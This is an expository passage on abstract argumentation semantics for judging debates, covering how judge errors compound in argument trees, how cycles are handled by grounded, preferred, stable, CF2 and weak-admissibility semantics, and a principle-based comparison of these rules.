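In a single line of argument, a mistake about the last attack always changes the winner. Suppose c₂ attacks c₁, which attacks the root claim c₀, and both attacks should succeed. Then c₂ is in, c₁ is out and c₀ is in. If the judge wrongly rejects the attack from c₂, c₁ is in and c₀ is out. Each claim's label depends only on whether its attacker is in and the attack succeeds, so changing c₁'s label also changes c₀'s. But if the judge wrongly rejects only the attack from c₁, c₀ stays in, because c₁ is out and a mistake about an attack matters only if the attacker is in.

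In a tree with several branches, a mistake near the leaves may not change who wins, because other replies can make up for it. In the seven-argument Bali tree, for instance, the proponent still wins if the judge wrongly rejects the weather records, because the point about short showers answers the objection about rain either way.

A judge's mistake is harder to offset near the root. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound objection to the root claim, nothing the debaters said about that objection affects the outcome, and the opponent can win only with another sound objection.

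These mistakes add up. Suppose all six attacks in the Bali tree should succeed, and the judge wrongly rejects each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The passport objection defeats the root claim if the judge rejects the reply about the expedited service but accepts the objection itself, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rain objection defeats the root claim with probability about 0.08. The proponent, who should win, therefore loses about 16 percent of the time, although the judge is wrong about any single attack only 10 percent of the time.

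The damage grows with the number of objections. If a correct root claim faces ten bad objections, each with one good reply, the proponent survives with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 percent. With two good replies to each objection, this rises to about 91 percent. By contrast, a correct opponent with three sound, unanswered objections loses only if the judge rejects all three, which has a probability of one in a thousand.

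These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent. A judge who distrusts technical language, for example, may reject both good replies for the same reason, and the second reply would then add little protection. Experiments with human and AI judges have measured several such biases.

The judge can also make the opposite mistake and accept an attack that should fail, such as the remark about Bali's beaches. This is most dangerous when the attack is a leaf, meaning that nobody has replied to it.

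Reversing the judge's answers one at a time shows which judgments matter most, meaning those that change the winner. In the Bali tree, only the answers about the expedited service and the short showers do this, so those two questions are worth putting to the judge again, or to a second judge.

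## Claims that attack each other in a circle

A debate stays a tree as long as we count every occurrence of a claim as a new argument. If we merge the copies, it may turn out to contain a cycle. Suppose the traveller's flight to Bali leaves in five weeks, somebody has to sign for the passport, and the traveller will be away from home in the second week. The opponent raises two objections to the root claim R, that the traveller should go, and the debaters argue about each on its own branch:

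- O₁: the passport will arrive after the flight. The proponent replies with a, that it takes two weeks, and the opponent answers with b, that it takes eight.
- O₂: nobody will be at home to sign for the passport. The proponent replies with b, that it takes eight weeks, and the opponent answers with a, that it takes two.

Neither branch repeats a claim, but the tree labels argument a "out" on the first branch and "in" on the second. If we merge the copies, a and b attack each other. Grounded semantics then leaves all five arguments undecided. The preferred extensions are {a, O₂} and {b, O₁}. R is out in both because the proponent needs both estimates to answer the two objections, and each extension contains only one.

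Debaters can also create a cycle by repeating themselves. Suppose the only claims are a and b, with a as the root claim. The proponent says two weeks, the opponent says eight, the proponent says two again, and so on. After n replies, the exchange is a chain c₀, c₁, …, cₙ, where cᵢ is a when i is even and b when i is odd. Under the last-unrefuted rule, the proponent wins exactly when n is even. The proponent therefore wins with a limit of 100 replies and loses with a limit of 101, even though every reply after the first repeats an earlier claim.

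Grounded semantics agrees with the last-unrefuted rule on this and every other chain, and leaves a and b undecided only if the judge recognises that c₀, c₂ and c₄ are the same claim. *Study of cycles* avoids singling out one depth by treating a cycle as infinitely many branches of attack and defence, each with a known finite length. Banning repetition isn't neutral either. If the proponent may not repeat a, the debate ends after b and the opponent wins. If only the opponent may not repeat a claim, the proponent wins by repeating a.

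### Even and odd cycles

Three small examples show how the standard semantics treat cycles:

- *Two estimates*: a and b attack each other, as above.
- *Three witnesses*: Ada calls Ben a liar, Ben calls Cora a liar, and Cora calls Ada a liar. If a, b and c are their testimonies, a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a.
- *A self-defeating claim*: the opponent says s, "nothing anyone says in this debate can be trusted". This attacks the root claim r, but it also attacks itself.

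| Example | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates | ∅, {a}, {b} | ∅ | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} |
| Three witnesses | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |
| Self-defeating claim | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |

Each estimate attacks its only attacker, so we can accept each one by itself. We can't do this with the witnesses, because defending Ada against Cora would require accepting Ben, whom Ada calls a liar, and the same problem arises for the other two. In the last example, only s attacks s, so r has no defender that we could accept.

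The first two examples have different outcomes because one cycle has an even number of claims and the other has an odd number. If every attack goes one way round a cycle and no outside claim attacks any claim in it, the labels "in" and "out" have to alternate. With an even number of claims, they can alternate starting from either label, so there are two rival outcomes. With an odd number, alternating would give the first claim the opposite of the label it started with. Every claim must then be labelled "undecided", which stable semantics does not allow. The same is true of a claim that attacks itself, since it forms a cycle of length one.

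When the witnesses' dispute is argued in turns, the proponent cites Ada, the opponent replies with Cora, and the proponent answers with Ben. The opponent must then cite Ada, the witness the proponent set out to defend. Each time the debate goes round the cycle, each witness's testimony switches sides.

An odd cycle anywhere in the framework can leave it without a stable extension, even if the cycle has nothing to do with the root claim.

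### Odd cycles that do no harm

*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) states that preferred and stable extensions coincide if there are no odd cycles, and that there is only one preferred extension if there are no even cycles. A debate can therefore have more than one preferred extension only if it contains an even cycle, and can lack a stable extension only if it contains an odd cycle.

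Dung's original condition for preferred and stable extensions to coincide also covers infinite debates. It rules out any endless sequence of arguments in which each one both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends the one before. In a finite graph, this is equivalent to having no odd cycles, because an argument on an odd cycle indirectly attacks and indirectly defends itself. Zhang and Liu point out that Moses Richardson's 1953 theorem in graph theory already implied part of this result, namely that every finite framework without odd cycles has a stable extension.

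Many odd cycles are harmless, though, and the conditions that Zhang and Liu published in October 2026 identify some of them. They choose a class of chains of attacks and say that x comes before y if two chains in the class lead to y, one from x and one from something x attacks. If no claim attacks itself and no sequence of claims goes back for ever in this relation, every preferred extension is stable. Taking all chains of even length gives Dung's condition. Smaller classes make the condition easier to meet. For finite debates, the approach yields these tests, the first of which Pierre Duchet had already proved:

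- Preferred and stable extensions coincide if every odd cycle includes at least two mutual attacks.
- They also coincide if no claim attacks itself and every cycle includes at least one mutual attack.

The three rival destinations pass both tests when they all attack one another, but fail both when the judge's circular preferences leave only one-way attacks. The cycle of three witnesses passes the second test if Ben calls both Ada and Cora liars, because it then includes one mutual attack. Ben can answer Ada, the only witness against him, so {b} is the only preferred extension and it is stable.

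An outside claim can also break a cycle. Suppose an undisputed expert, e, shows that Ada lied. Then a is out, b is in and c is out, so {b, e} is stable. Zhang and Liu's test for cases like this ignores an attacker if another attacker of the same claim is open to only some of the same attacks. They also prove that a finite framework has a stable extension if and only if some admissible set attacks at least one claim in every odd cycle that contains fewer than two mutual attacks.

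### Choosing within a cycle

When nothing breaks the cycle, one can relax stable semantics in several ways. *Semi-stable* semantics keeps the complete labellings whose set of undecided claims is minimal, again under inclusion. As Baroni and colleagues explain, these are exactly the stable labellings if any exist. A finite framework always has at least one semi-stable labelling, but the only complete labelling of the witnesses and the root claim r leaves them all undecided, so semi-stable semantics does too.

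*Stage* semantics, which Bart Verheij introduced in 1996, does not require admissibility. A stage extension is a conflict-free set whose members, together with the claims they attack, include as many claims as possible. For the witnesses, the stage extensions are {a}, {b} and {c}. In each case, we accept one witness without answering the accusation against them. For the self-defeating claim, the stage extension is {r}.

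Stage semantics can also accept an argument despite a good refutation. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks itself, and nothing attacks x. One stage extension is {x}, as we would expect, but {y} is another, because it settles z, which {x} leaves undecided, even though it leaves x undecided instead. A debater could therefore make an objection that nobody answers and still see its target accepted in one of the outcomes. Baroni and colleagues find this hard to justify, and it seems worse in a rule for debates, where debaters are supposed to answer objections.

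*CF2* semantics, which Baroni and Giacomin proposed in 2003, avoids this by working through the graph in order:

1. Divide the claims into groups, so that within each group every claim can reach every other through a chain of attacks. A claim that is not on a cycle with any other forms a group of its own.
2. Start with the groups that no other group attacks. From each, choose a conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged.
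3. Remove the claims in later groups that the chosen claims attack, and apply the same procedure to what remains, dividing it into new groups if necessary.

In the example with x, y and z, CF2 accepts x first and then removes y, so the only extension is {x}. More generally, every CF2 extension contains the grounded extension. CF2 gives the same results as stage semantics for the witnesses and the self-defeating claim.

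The weak point of CF2 is its second step, which ignores the direction of attacks within a group. In a cycle of six claims, a₁ attacks a₂, a₂ attacks a₃, and so on up to a₆, which attacks a₁. CF2 gives the two alternating sets {a₁, a₃, a₅} and {a₂, a₄, a₆}, but also {a₁, a₄}, {a₂, a₅} and {a₃, a₆}. Accepting only a₁ and a₄ leaves a₃'s attack on a₄ unanswered, even though either alternating set would answer every attack on its members. CF2's successor, *stage2*, uses stage extensions within each group and keeps only the two alternating sets.

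### Ignoring claims that defeat themselves

A debater may be able to keep a claim from being accepted without the judge choosing among the witnesses. Suppose Ben's testimony also attacks claim d, that the suspect was at the scene. Grounded and preferred semantics leave d undecided, even though Ben's testimony is itself part of a cycle that nobody can resolve.

Dung noticed the simplest version of this problem at the end of the 1995 paper, remarking that one can argue for accepting a claim whose only attacker defeats itself. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht took up the suggestion in 2020 in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*. In their view, a claim shouldn't have to counterattack an argument that defeats itself, and a position needs to answer only attackers that have some chance of being accepted.

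The definition of *weak admissibility* uses the *reduct* of a set E, which is the graph left after removing E and everything E attacks. E is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set in the reduct. The definition refers to itself, but each step applies it to a smaller graph, so the procedure ends.

- For {r}, the reduct contains only s, which attacks itself and therefore belongs to no conflict-free set. So {r} is weakly admissible.
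- For {a}, we remove Ada and Ben. Cora's testimony is left with no attackers, so we have to take it seriously, and it attacks a. Hence {a} is not weakly admissible. The same reasoning excludes {b} and {c}.
- For {d}, the reduct is the whole cycle of witnesses. We have just seen that no testimony in it is acceptable, so Ben's attack doesn't count and {d} is weakly admissible.

If the undisputed expert then shows that Ada lied, Ben's testimony becomes acceptable and d is rejected. So the rule does not disregard a witness merely for being on an odd cycle. It also gives a sensible result in Skiba and colleagues' murder case, where the testimony against the alibi attacks itself. There, the rule accepts the alibi and rejects the claim of guilt.

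Every admissible set is also weakly admissible, and deleting the self-attacking claims from a framework leaves its weakly admissible sets unchanged. However, the weak semantics lack some convenient features of the standard ones. For example, a framework can have several weakly grounded extensions. Berthold and colleagues also find that when claims can support one another, deleting self-attacking assumptions can change the result.

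A self-attacking claim may still deserve some weight. Suppose the opponent says "nothing anyone says in this debate can be trusted." This refutes itself, but the opponent may have good evidence for a narrower claim that doesn't, such as "nothing the proponent says can be trusted." If the judge deletes the original claim, they will never consider that evidence. It would be better to let the opponent restate the claim before discarding the original.

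### Comparing rival positions

Bodanza and Tohmé (2009), in *Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles*, had already proposed two semantics for such cases, called sustainable and tolerant. The related idea of *cogency* compares sets of arguments in pairs. According to Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, a set E is at least as cogent as a set E′ if E is admissible when we keep only the arguments in E and E′. E is cogent if no other set is strictly more cogent, which means that E is at least as cogent as any set that is at least as cogent as E.

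The root claim r passes this test, because s is not conflict-free and so cannot form a rival position. None of the witnesses passes, because in direct comparisons Cora beats Ada, Ben beats Cora and Ada beats Ben. Under a weaker version, *cyclic cogency*, a loss doesn't count if the loser also beats the winner indirectly, through a chain of victories. This is true of all three witnesses, so each is acceptable on its own.

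In November 2025 Bodanza proved that every cogent set is weakly admissible. Suppose a cogent set E were not weakly admissible. E is conflict-free, so some weakly admissible set E′ in its reduct must attack it. E does not attack E′, because the reduct contains nothing that E attacks. When we compare the two, E′ is therefore admissible and E is not, so E′ is strictly more cogent, which contradicts the assumption that E is cogent.

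The converse is false. If a attacks b and b attacks c, then {c} is weakly admissible because b, its only attacker, loses to a. But {c} is not cogent, because {b} beats it when the two sets are compared without a. Adding a fixes this, since {a, c} satisfies both definitions. In the witness case, {d} loses to {b} and no such fix exists. Adding Ada answers Ben but leaves the set open to attack from Cora, and adding Cora does not answer Ben.

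The table gives the verdicts on all four examples. For weak admissibility and cogency it shows only the largest sets.

| Semantics | Two estimates | Three witnesses | Self-defeating claim | Ben attacks d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-stable | {a}, {b} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Stage, CF2, stage2 | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b}, {c} | {r} | {a, d}, {b}, {c, d} |
| Weakly admissible | {a}, {b} | ∅ | {r} | {d} |
| Cogent | {a}, {b} | ∅ | {r} | ∅ |

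A debate can turn out better for d than these comparisons suggest, because a debater who has cited Ben cannot then cite Cora. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) builds this restriction into a game. Each side commits to a conflict-free set of claims, and may add claims but never retract them. On each turn, a player's new set must answer the attacks that the other side's latest set makes on it, and the opponent's new set must also make an attack that the proponent has not yet answered. A player who cannot move loses. A claim is *tenable* if a proponent who starts from it can always either win or keep answering forever.

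In the witness case, the proponent claims d, the opponent cites Ben, and the proponent replies with Ada. The opponent would now need Cora to discredit Ada, but is already committed to Ben, who calls Cora a liar, so the proponent wins. If the root claim is instead that Ada is telling the truth, the opponent cites Cora and the proponent has no reply, because Ben's testimony conflicts with the root claim.

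Tenability allows the proponent's reply to depend on the objection, which can be too generous. Andrews and colleagues imagine that Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr Green says it was the east. Mrs White says that Mustard and Professor Plum were in the lounge with her, which discredits Mustard. Plum says that Green and White were in the study with him, which discredits Green. The denial is tenable because each accusation has an answer, but it is out in both preferred extensions because White and Plum contradict each other, so no consistent story answers both accusations. Holding the opponent to one accusation is fair if the debate follows one line, but if the judge compares several lines, the proponent could tell a different story on each.

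### Three witnesses or four

Some researchers object to any rule under which the length of a cycle matters. Gabbay (2012) quotes this argument from the paper that set out CF2 in detail: "Symmetry reasons suggest that all cycles should be treated equally". When three witnesses each call the next a liar, preferred semantics lets us believe nobody. If a fourth joins the circle, it lets us believe either the first and third or the second and fourth. It seems odd that adding an accuser no more reliable than the rest should make it possible to believe Ada.

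Treating odd and even cycles equally requires giving up admissibility, since an odd cycle on its own has no admissible set except the empty one. Stage and CF2 semantics both give it up, but *Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) shows that they can still treat odd and even versions of the same pattern differently in a family of star-shaped graphs.

The asymmetry is correct on one reading of the example, in which each witness says only that the next witness's statement is false. If Ada's statement is true, Ben's is false, Cora's is true, and so Ada's is false. Assuming that Ada's is false leads in the same way to the conclusion that it is true. The three statements form a paradox, so a judge who refuses to pick a winner among them has not overlooked anything. With four witnesses there is no paradox, because every other statement can be true and the rest false.

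But a judge who hears that someone is a liar usually takes it to mean that the person is unreliable. Then we could believe Ada and distrust the other two, Ben because of what Ada says about him and Cora because she falsely called Ada a liar. Distrusting Cora for that reason amounts to an attack from Ada on Cora, which the graph leaves out. If we add it, along with the corresponding attacks from Ben on Ada and from Cora on Ben, every attack becomes mutual, and {a}, {b} and {c} are stable extensions under the ordinary definition. At least in this example, the judge can get equal treatment by recording the missing attacks, without changing the semantics.

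## Choosing a semantics by its formal properties

Recording the missing attacks settles the example of the three witnesses, but a judge has to commit to a rule before seeing the graph, and no list of examples covers every graph that debaters might produce. In *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*, Baroni and Giacomin (2007) judged that examples were becoming less adequate for comparing semantics as the number of semantics grew. They proposed general criteria instead. Each criterion is a property that a good rule should have on every graph, and one either proves that a semantics has it or finds a graph on which the property fails.

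Ten years later, *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (van der Torre and Vesic, 2017) applied this method to fifteen semantics and twenty-seven properties, or *principles*. The paper compares the method to voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow introduced classifying voting rules by the conditions they satisfy. The method can also guide the search for new semantics. Baroni and Giacomin defined a principle called resolution in 2007, and semantics based on it followed in 2011. *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) added principles about how adding or removing a single attack affects the extensions.

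### Answering every attack

A semantics satisfies *admissibility* if every extension is an admissible set, and *reinstatement* if every extension contains all the claims it defends. Stage and CF2 semantics violate both properties in the example of the three witnesses, because they allow {a} as an extension.

Stage semantics has the worse fault because it can leave out a claim that nobody attacks, whereas CF2 leaves out a defended claim only when the defence is partly circular. Baroni and Giacomin distinguish the two faults using a stricter notion of defence, under which a claim may not help to defend itself. If a and b attack each other, {a} defends a only through a's own counterattack, so the defence is not *strong*. In a strongly admissible set, every claim ultimately rests on claims that nobody attacks. Berthold and colleagues explain that this addresses circular justifications, which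 ordinary admissibility allows. Among the standard semantics, only grounded semantics guarantees strong admissibility.

### Voiding a debate

Suppose the root claim b is that the traveller should go to Bali, and the opponent objects in a that the passport will not arrive in time. The proponent has no answer, but adds a third claim s, "this sentence is false", which attacks only itself. Preferred and grounded semantics still accept a, so the opponent wins. Under stable semantics, the debate now has no extension, because only s attacks s. The proponent has therefore avoided losing by adding an irrelevant claim that leaves the debate without a verdict.

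A losing opponent can also add s. If the root claim has to belong to at least one stable extension, this defeats any root claim, even one that nobody has attacked. Banning claims that contradict themselves would not help much, because three unrelated witnesses who call one another liars in a circle have the same effect.

Baroni and colleagues discuss two properties that rule this out. A framework *contaminates* a semantics if its extensions under that semantics stay the same whatever separate framework we add to it. The claim s contaminates stable semantics because s has no stable extension, either by itself or combined with any separate debate. A semantics is *crash resistant* if no framework contaminates it.

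*Non-interference* is stronger. It requires that parts of the graph with no attacks between them do not affect each other. For example, a rule could apply grounded semantics when the number of claims is even and accept nothing when the number is odd. This rule is crash resistant, because no addition determines the result of every debate, but adding one unconnected claim can still change whether it accepts the claim *a*. Of the eight semantics that Baroni and colleagues compare, stable semantics lacks both properties and the other seven have both.

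### Branches that should not matter

Non-interference protects the verdict only from unconnected claims, and most claims in a debate have some connection to the rest. *Directionality* covers connected claims too. If a attacks b, then a bears on whether we should accept b, but not the other way around.

To make this exact, call a set of claims U *unattacked* if no claim outside U attacks a claim in U. Write σ(F) for the extensions of a framework F, and F↓U for the framework that remains when we keep only U and the attacks within it. A semantics is directional if, for every unattacked set U,

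σ(F↓U) = {E ∩ U : E ∈ σ(F)}.

In other words, we can judge U alone, or judge the whole debate and then look only at U, and get the same outcomes.

Naive semantics, which accepts any largest conflict-free set, can fail with only two claims. When a is the only claim, it gives {a}. If we add a claim b that a attacks, it gives two sets, {a} and {b}. So a debater could make an unanswered claim doubtful just by adding a claim that it attacks.

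For a winner rule, the unattacked set that matters contains the root claim and every claim with a chain of attacks leading to it. No outside claim can attack this set, because any attacker would already belong to it. Under a directional semantics, the judge can therefore decide the root claim's status from this set alone. If the case for Bali attacks the case for Alaska, but no chain of attacks leads from Alaska back to Bali, arguing about Alaska's hotels won't change the verdict on Bali.

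Semi-stable semantics, which keeps the complete labellings with the fewest undecided claims, doesn't have this property. Suppose Ada and Ben each call the other a liar, so we could believe either. Ben also calls a third witness, Dora, a liar, and Dora contradicts herself but says nothing about the other two. In the graph, Ada's claim (a) and Ben's (b) attack each other, b attacks Dora's testimony (s), and s attacks itself. The complete extensions are ∅, {a} and {b}. Accepting a leaves s undecided, while accepting b leaves nothing undecided, so {b} is the only semi-stable extension. Ben may well be right about Dora, but that has no bearing on whether Ada is lying.

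Irrelevant claims can also restore an outcome. If Ada calls a fourth witness, Ed, a liar, and Ed's testimony contradicts itself too, then each position settles one claim that the other leaves undecided, so both {a} and {b} are semi-stable again. At Giacomin's suggestion, Van der Torre and Vesic treat removing outcomes and creating them as separate failures. Under stable semantics, they find, claims outside an unattacked set can remove outcomes for that set but never create them, while under semi-stable and stage semantics such claims can do both.

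Directionality does not protect the root claim from a bad objection aimed directly at it. Grounded and preferred semantics are both directional, yet both leave the root claim undecided if the opponent says that nothing said in the debate can be trusted. The protection directionality does give depends on the judge correctly identifying which claims attack which, since an irrelevant remark that a debater passes off as an attack can then affect the root claim. For debates with infinitely many possible claims, *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* shows that directionality fails in general for extended versions of semantics such as CF2, although some of them keep it when every claim has only finitely many attackers.

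### Judging a debate in parts

A long debate is easier to judge if the judge can settle an early dispute and use only the result later. The debate divides naturally into the groups that CF2 uses, which graph theorists call *strongly connected components*. A semantics is *decomposable* if we can work out the labels in each group from the group itself and the labels of its outside attackers.

In the three-claim Bali graph, the two passport estimates a and b form one group and the root claim c forms another. Under preferred semantics, the judge labels the estimates first. The judge can then label c without knowing why b got its label, because c is in if b is out and out if b is in.

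Under the weak semantics, which discount self-defeating attackers, the reason an attacker is undecided can affect whether its target is accepted. In *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*, Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre compare two graphs in which b attacks c. In the first, b also attacks itself; in the second, a and b attack each other. Weakly grounded semantics, which takes the smallest weakly complete extensions, leaves b undecided in both graphs but accepts c only in the first. So b's label alone doesn't determine whether c is accepted. This is hard to call a defect, because the semantics is meant to distinguish self-defeating objections from unresolved disputes.

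Dauphin and colleagues also show that weakly complete and weakly grounded semantics are not directional, which is more serious. When a and b attack each other and there are no other claims, the only weakly grounded extension is empty. Suppose we add three claims, c, d and e, where b attacks c, c attacks d, d attacks e, and e attacks c. The weakly grounded extensions are now {a} and {b, d}, although none of the new claims attacks a or b. If the root claim only has to be in at least one extension, a proponent defending a could turn a standoff into a win by adding these claims.

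Dauphin and colleagues propose *qualified* semantics as an alternative. These evaluate the groups in order but treat an undecided attacker from an earlier group as if it were out. Qualified preferred semantics is decomposable and directional, and it accepts a root claim whose only attacker defeats itself. Qualified grounded semantics is much worse for debates because it also accepts the trip to Bali while the argument about the passport is still unresolved.

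Even qualified preferred semantics helps only when the self-defeating claim is in an earlier group. Suppose s attacks both itself and the root claim r. If the opponent adds a claim x that attacks s and is attacked by r, then r, x and s form a single group, and r is undecided again.

### The main semantics compared

The table combines the results of Baroni and colleagues, van der Torre and Vesic, and Dauphin and colleagues. It includes *ideal* semantics, which accepts the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. The definition of "decomposable" differs slightly between the first nine rows and the last four.

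| Semantics | Number of extensions | Admissibility | Reinstatement | Crash resistance and non-interference | Directionality | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | one or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grounded | one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferred | one or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stable | possibly none | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Semi-stable | one or more | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
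| Ideal | one | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stage | one or more | no | no | yes | no | no |
| CF2 | one or more | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stage2 | one or more | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Weakly complete | one or more | no | yes | – | no | no |
| Weakly grounded | one or more | no | yes | – | no | no |
| Weakly preferred | one or more | no | yes | – | open | open |
| Qualified preferred | one or more | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

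The dashes mark properties that Dauphin and colleagues did not check, though under the definition of weak admissibility, unconnected claims cannot affect one another. Directionality implies non-interference, which implies crash resistance. Gratie formulates decomposition as a stronger version of directionality, but under the definition in the table, stable semantics is decomposable without being directional. This is because a later group may have no acceptable outcome, which invalidates whatever the judge decided about the earlier groups.

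Tables like this are worth checking by hand. Van der Torre and Vesic's table marks *eager* semantics, which accepts the largest admissible set inside every semi-stable extension, as directional, but their text gives a counterexample. The text is right, because under eager semantics we believe Ben when Dora testifies and nobody when she doesn't. Researchers also disagree about weakly preferred semantics. Its inventors stated that it is directional but gave no proof, and Dauphin and colleagues list the question as open.

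### Checking the last-unrefuted rule

A semantics takes a whole graph, but the last-unrefuted rule takes only one line of play. The same graph can produce either winner depending on which line the debaters play, as the seven-argument Bali tree shows. Each line, treated as a graph, is a chain. On chains the rule agrees with grounded semantics, so there it has every property in the table.

In the line that the opponent wins (R, B2, C2, D1), the rule accepts the objection about the rainy season, B2, and the weather records, D1. In the whole tree, this set is not admissible, because nothing in it answers the point about short showers. It also violates reinstatement, because it leaves out two claims that nobody attacks, the expedited service and the showers.

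The rule does surprisingly well on directionality if the judge requires each claim to attack the one before. Every claim then belongs to a chain of attacks leading to the root, so neither debater can play "this sentence is false", which attacks only itself. Stable and semi-stable semantics don't protect the result from claims outside such chains. But if the judge accepts any remark as a reply, whoever speaks last wins under the rule, even with an irrelevant remark.

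The last-unrefuted rule also gives a winner when the graph is just two claims attacking each other, which no semantics with a single extension can do. All the semantics in the table satisfy *language independence*, which means that only the pattern of attacks matters, not the names of the claims. Swapping the names a and b leaves this graph unchanged, so a single extension containing a would also have to contain b. But the two conflict, so the extension must be empty. The last-unrefuted rule breaks the tie by who spoke last, which isn't in the graph.

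### Are principles just intuitions?

Choosing principles arguably relies on the same intuitions as judging examples. Some principles also conflict. Baroni and colleagues list one that forbids an extension from lying inside another, and one that requires any claim accepted in one extension and rejected in another to be undecided in a third. If a and b attack each other and a rule allows the extensions {a} and {b}, the second principle requires it to allow ∅ too, which violates the first because ∅ lies inside {a}. Baroni and colleagues think the first principle suits a single reasoner with a definite stance, while the second may be necessary for combining several people's judgments.

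Other principles are less convincing than they sound. Under one of them, a claim that is in every extension should stay in every extension when a mutual attack becomes one-way. Preferred semantics violates this. When Ben calls both Ada and Cora liars, {b} is the only preferred extension. If the judge rejects Ben's accusation against Ada, only the circle of accusations remains, and we can believe nobody. Ben's claim is no longer accepted, but the judge has just ruled against him, so it's hard to see why it should be.

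One reply is that the classification is useful whether or not anyone likes a particular principle, because it shows which intuitions people can hold together. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020), in *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts*, give an example with a principle they call *modularization*. A traveller is choosing between Paris and Las Vegas, and between train and plane. Once the traveller settles on Paris, train and plane are both still open, so Paris by train and Paris by plane should both be acceptable positions. More generally, if E is an extension of a graph, and E′ is an extension of E's reduct, then E and E′ together should be an extension of the graph.

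Baumann and colleagues prove that if a semantics satisfies modularization, accepts every weakly admissible set, and accepts only conflict-free sets, then it accepts no other sets. Suppose it accepted another conflict-free set E. Since E is not weakly admissible, some weakly admissible set E′ in the reduct of E attacks E. The semantics accepts E′ in the reduct, so by modularization it must accept the union of E and E′, which contains a conflict. A rule more permissive than weak admissibility must therefore violate modularization or accept sets with internal conflicts, which no collection of examples could have shown.

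In debate, some principles can be justified by the debaters' incentives as well as by intuitions about good reasoning. Debaters choose which claims to add, and they want to win, so a rule that lets irrelevant claims change the verdict gives them a reason to add such claims.

### An order of choice

I would not treat the properties as equally important for a debate judge. A sensible order is:

1. Insist on at least one extension and on non-interference. This removes stable semantics, and with it the promise that no claim stays undecided.
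2. Insist on directionality. This removes semi-stable and stage semantics, which leave fewer claims undecided than their rivals, and weakly complete and weakly grounded semantics. Weakly preferred semantics needs a proof before a judge can rely on it.
3. Insist on admissibility, since a debate is supposed to reward answers to objections. This removes CF2 and stage2, and with them the chance to believe one witness in a circle of three. It also removes the weakly preferred and qualified preferred semantics.
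4. If the debate is long enough to judge in parts, insist on decomposition. This removes ideal semantics, which gives a single outcome but sometimes accepts more than grounded semantics does.

Complete, grounded and preferred semantics pass all four tests. As a winner rule, complete semantics adds little to the other two, because a claim is in every complete extension exactly when it is in the grounded extension, and in at least one complete extension exactly when it is in at least one preferred extension.

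That leaves grounded and preferred semantics. Grounded semantics is easy to compute, gives one outcome and never accepts a claim because of a circular defence. But it gives the judge no verdict on a standoff, and sometimes none on a claim that would be accepted however the standoff ended. Preferred semantics gives the judge the rival positions and accepts such a claim in all of them, but it can take a lot of computation, and the judge needs a further rule to pick one winner from several positions.

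Both leave the root claim undecided if its only attacker defeats itself. A judge who finds this unacceptable can drop the third requirement and use qualified preferred semantics, but will then sometimes accept a root claim even though the proponent never answered the objection to it.

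## Accepting a claim in some or in all outcomes

Preferred semantics can return several rival positions, and the judge still has to turn them into one answer about the root claim. Suppose a traveller is deciding how to receive a new passport, and the debaters make four claims:

- d, the root claim: the traveller should choose home delivery.
- c attacks d: the passport will come in the fifth week, when nobody will be at home to sign for it.
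- a attacks c: the courier says that delivery takes two weeks.
- b attacks c: the passport office says that it takes eight weeks.

The two estimates contradict each other, so a and b attack each other. The opponent only assumes that the passport will come in the fifth week, so c doesn't attack either estimate in return.

The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}. The only other complete extension is ∅.

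| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, preferred | accepted | accepted | not accepted | accepted |
| Skeptical, preferred | not accepted | not accepted | not accepted | accepted |
| Grounded | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics gives the proponent the win because either estimate rules out the fifth week. Grounded semantics gives no verdict. As *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) points out, it accepts only what all the complete extensions share, and one of these is ∅, the position of someone who believes neither estimate. The two rules differ on d because only skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics excludes that position and so requires one of the estimates to be right.

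Under credulous acceptance, we accept both estimates. Horty (2002) makes the same point about Nixon in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*. If we accept every statement that at least one extension supports, we accept that Nixon was a pacifist and also that he wasn't, but we don't accept the conjunction, because no single extension contains it. We could take each statement to mean only that there is good reason to believe it, but then we still wouldn't know whether to conclude that Nixon was a pacifist. In a debate about the delivery time alone, whichever estimate was the root claim would win under credulous acceptance.

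The judge could instead pick one extension arbitrarily. Horty thinks people often and sensibly do this when they have to adopt some coherent view. But two judges could then name different winners from the same graph.

### Ideal semantics

A judge that uses skeptical acceptance may be unable to defend the claims it accepts. In the delivery debate, the judge accepts only d, and {d} is not admissible because it contains no answer to c. If the opponent asks what is wrong with c, the judge can't cite either estimate because it accepted neither.

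Ideal semantics avoids this by accepting an argument only if it belongs to an admissible set whose members are all skeptically accepted (Dvorák, Dunne and Woltran, *Parametric Properties of Ideal Semantics*). In the delivery debate, only the empty set qualifies, so ideal semantics, like grounded semantics, gives no verdict on d.

In other cases, ideal semantics can accept a claim that grounded semantics leaves undecided. When Ben, in the circle of three witnesses, calls both Ada and Cora liars, grounded semantics leaves him undecided because his only defence against Ada is his own accusation against her. Ideal semantics accepts him because {b} is admissible and is the only preferred extension.

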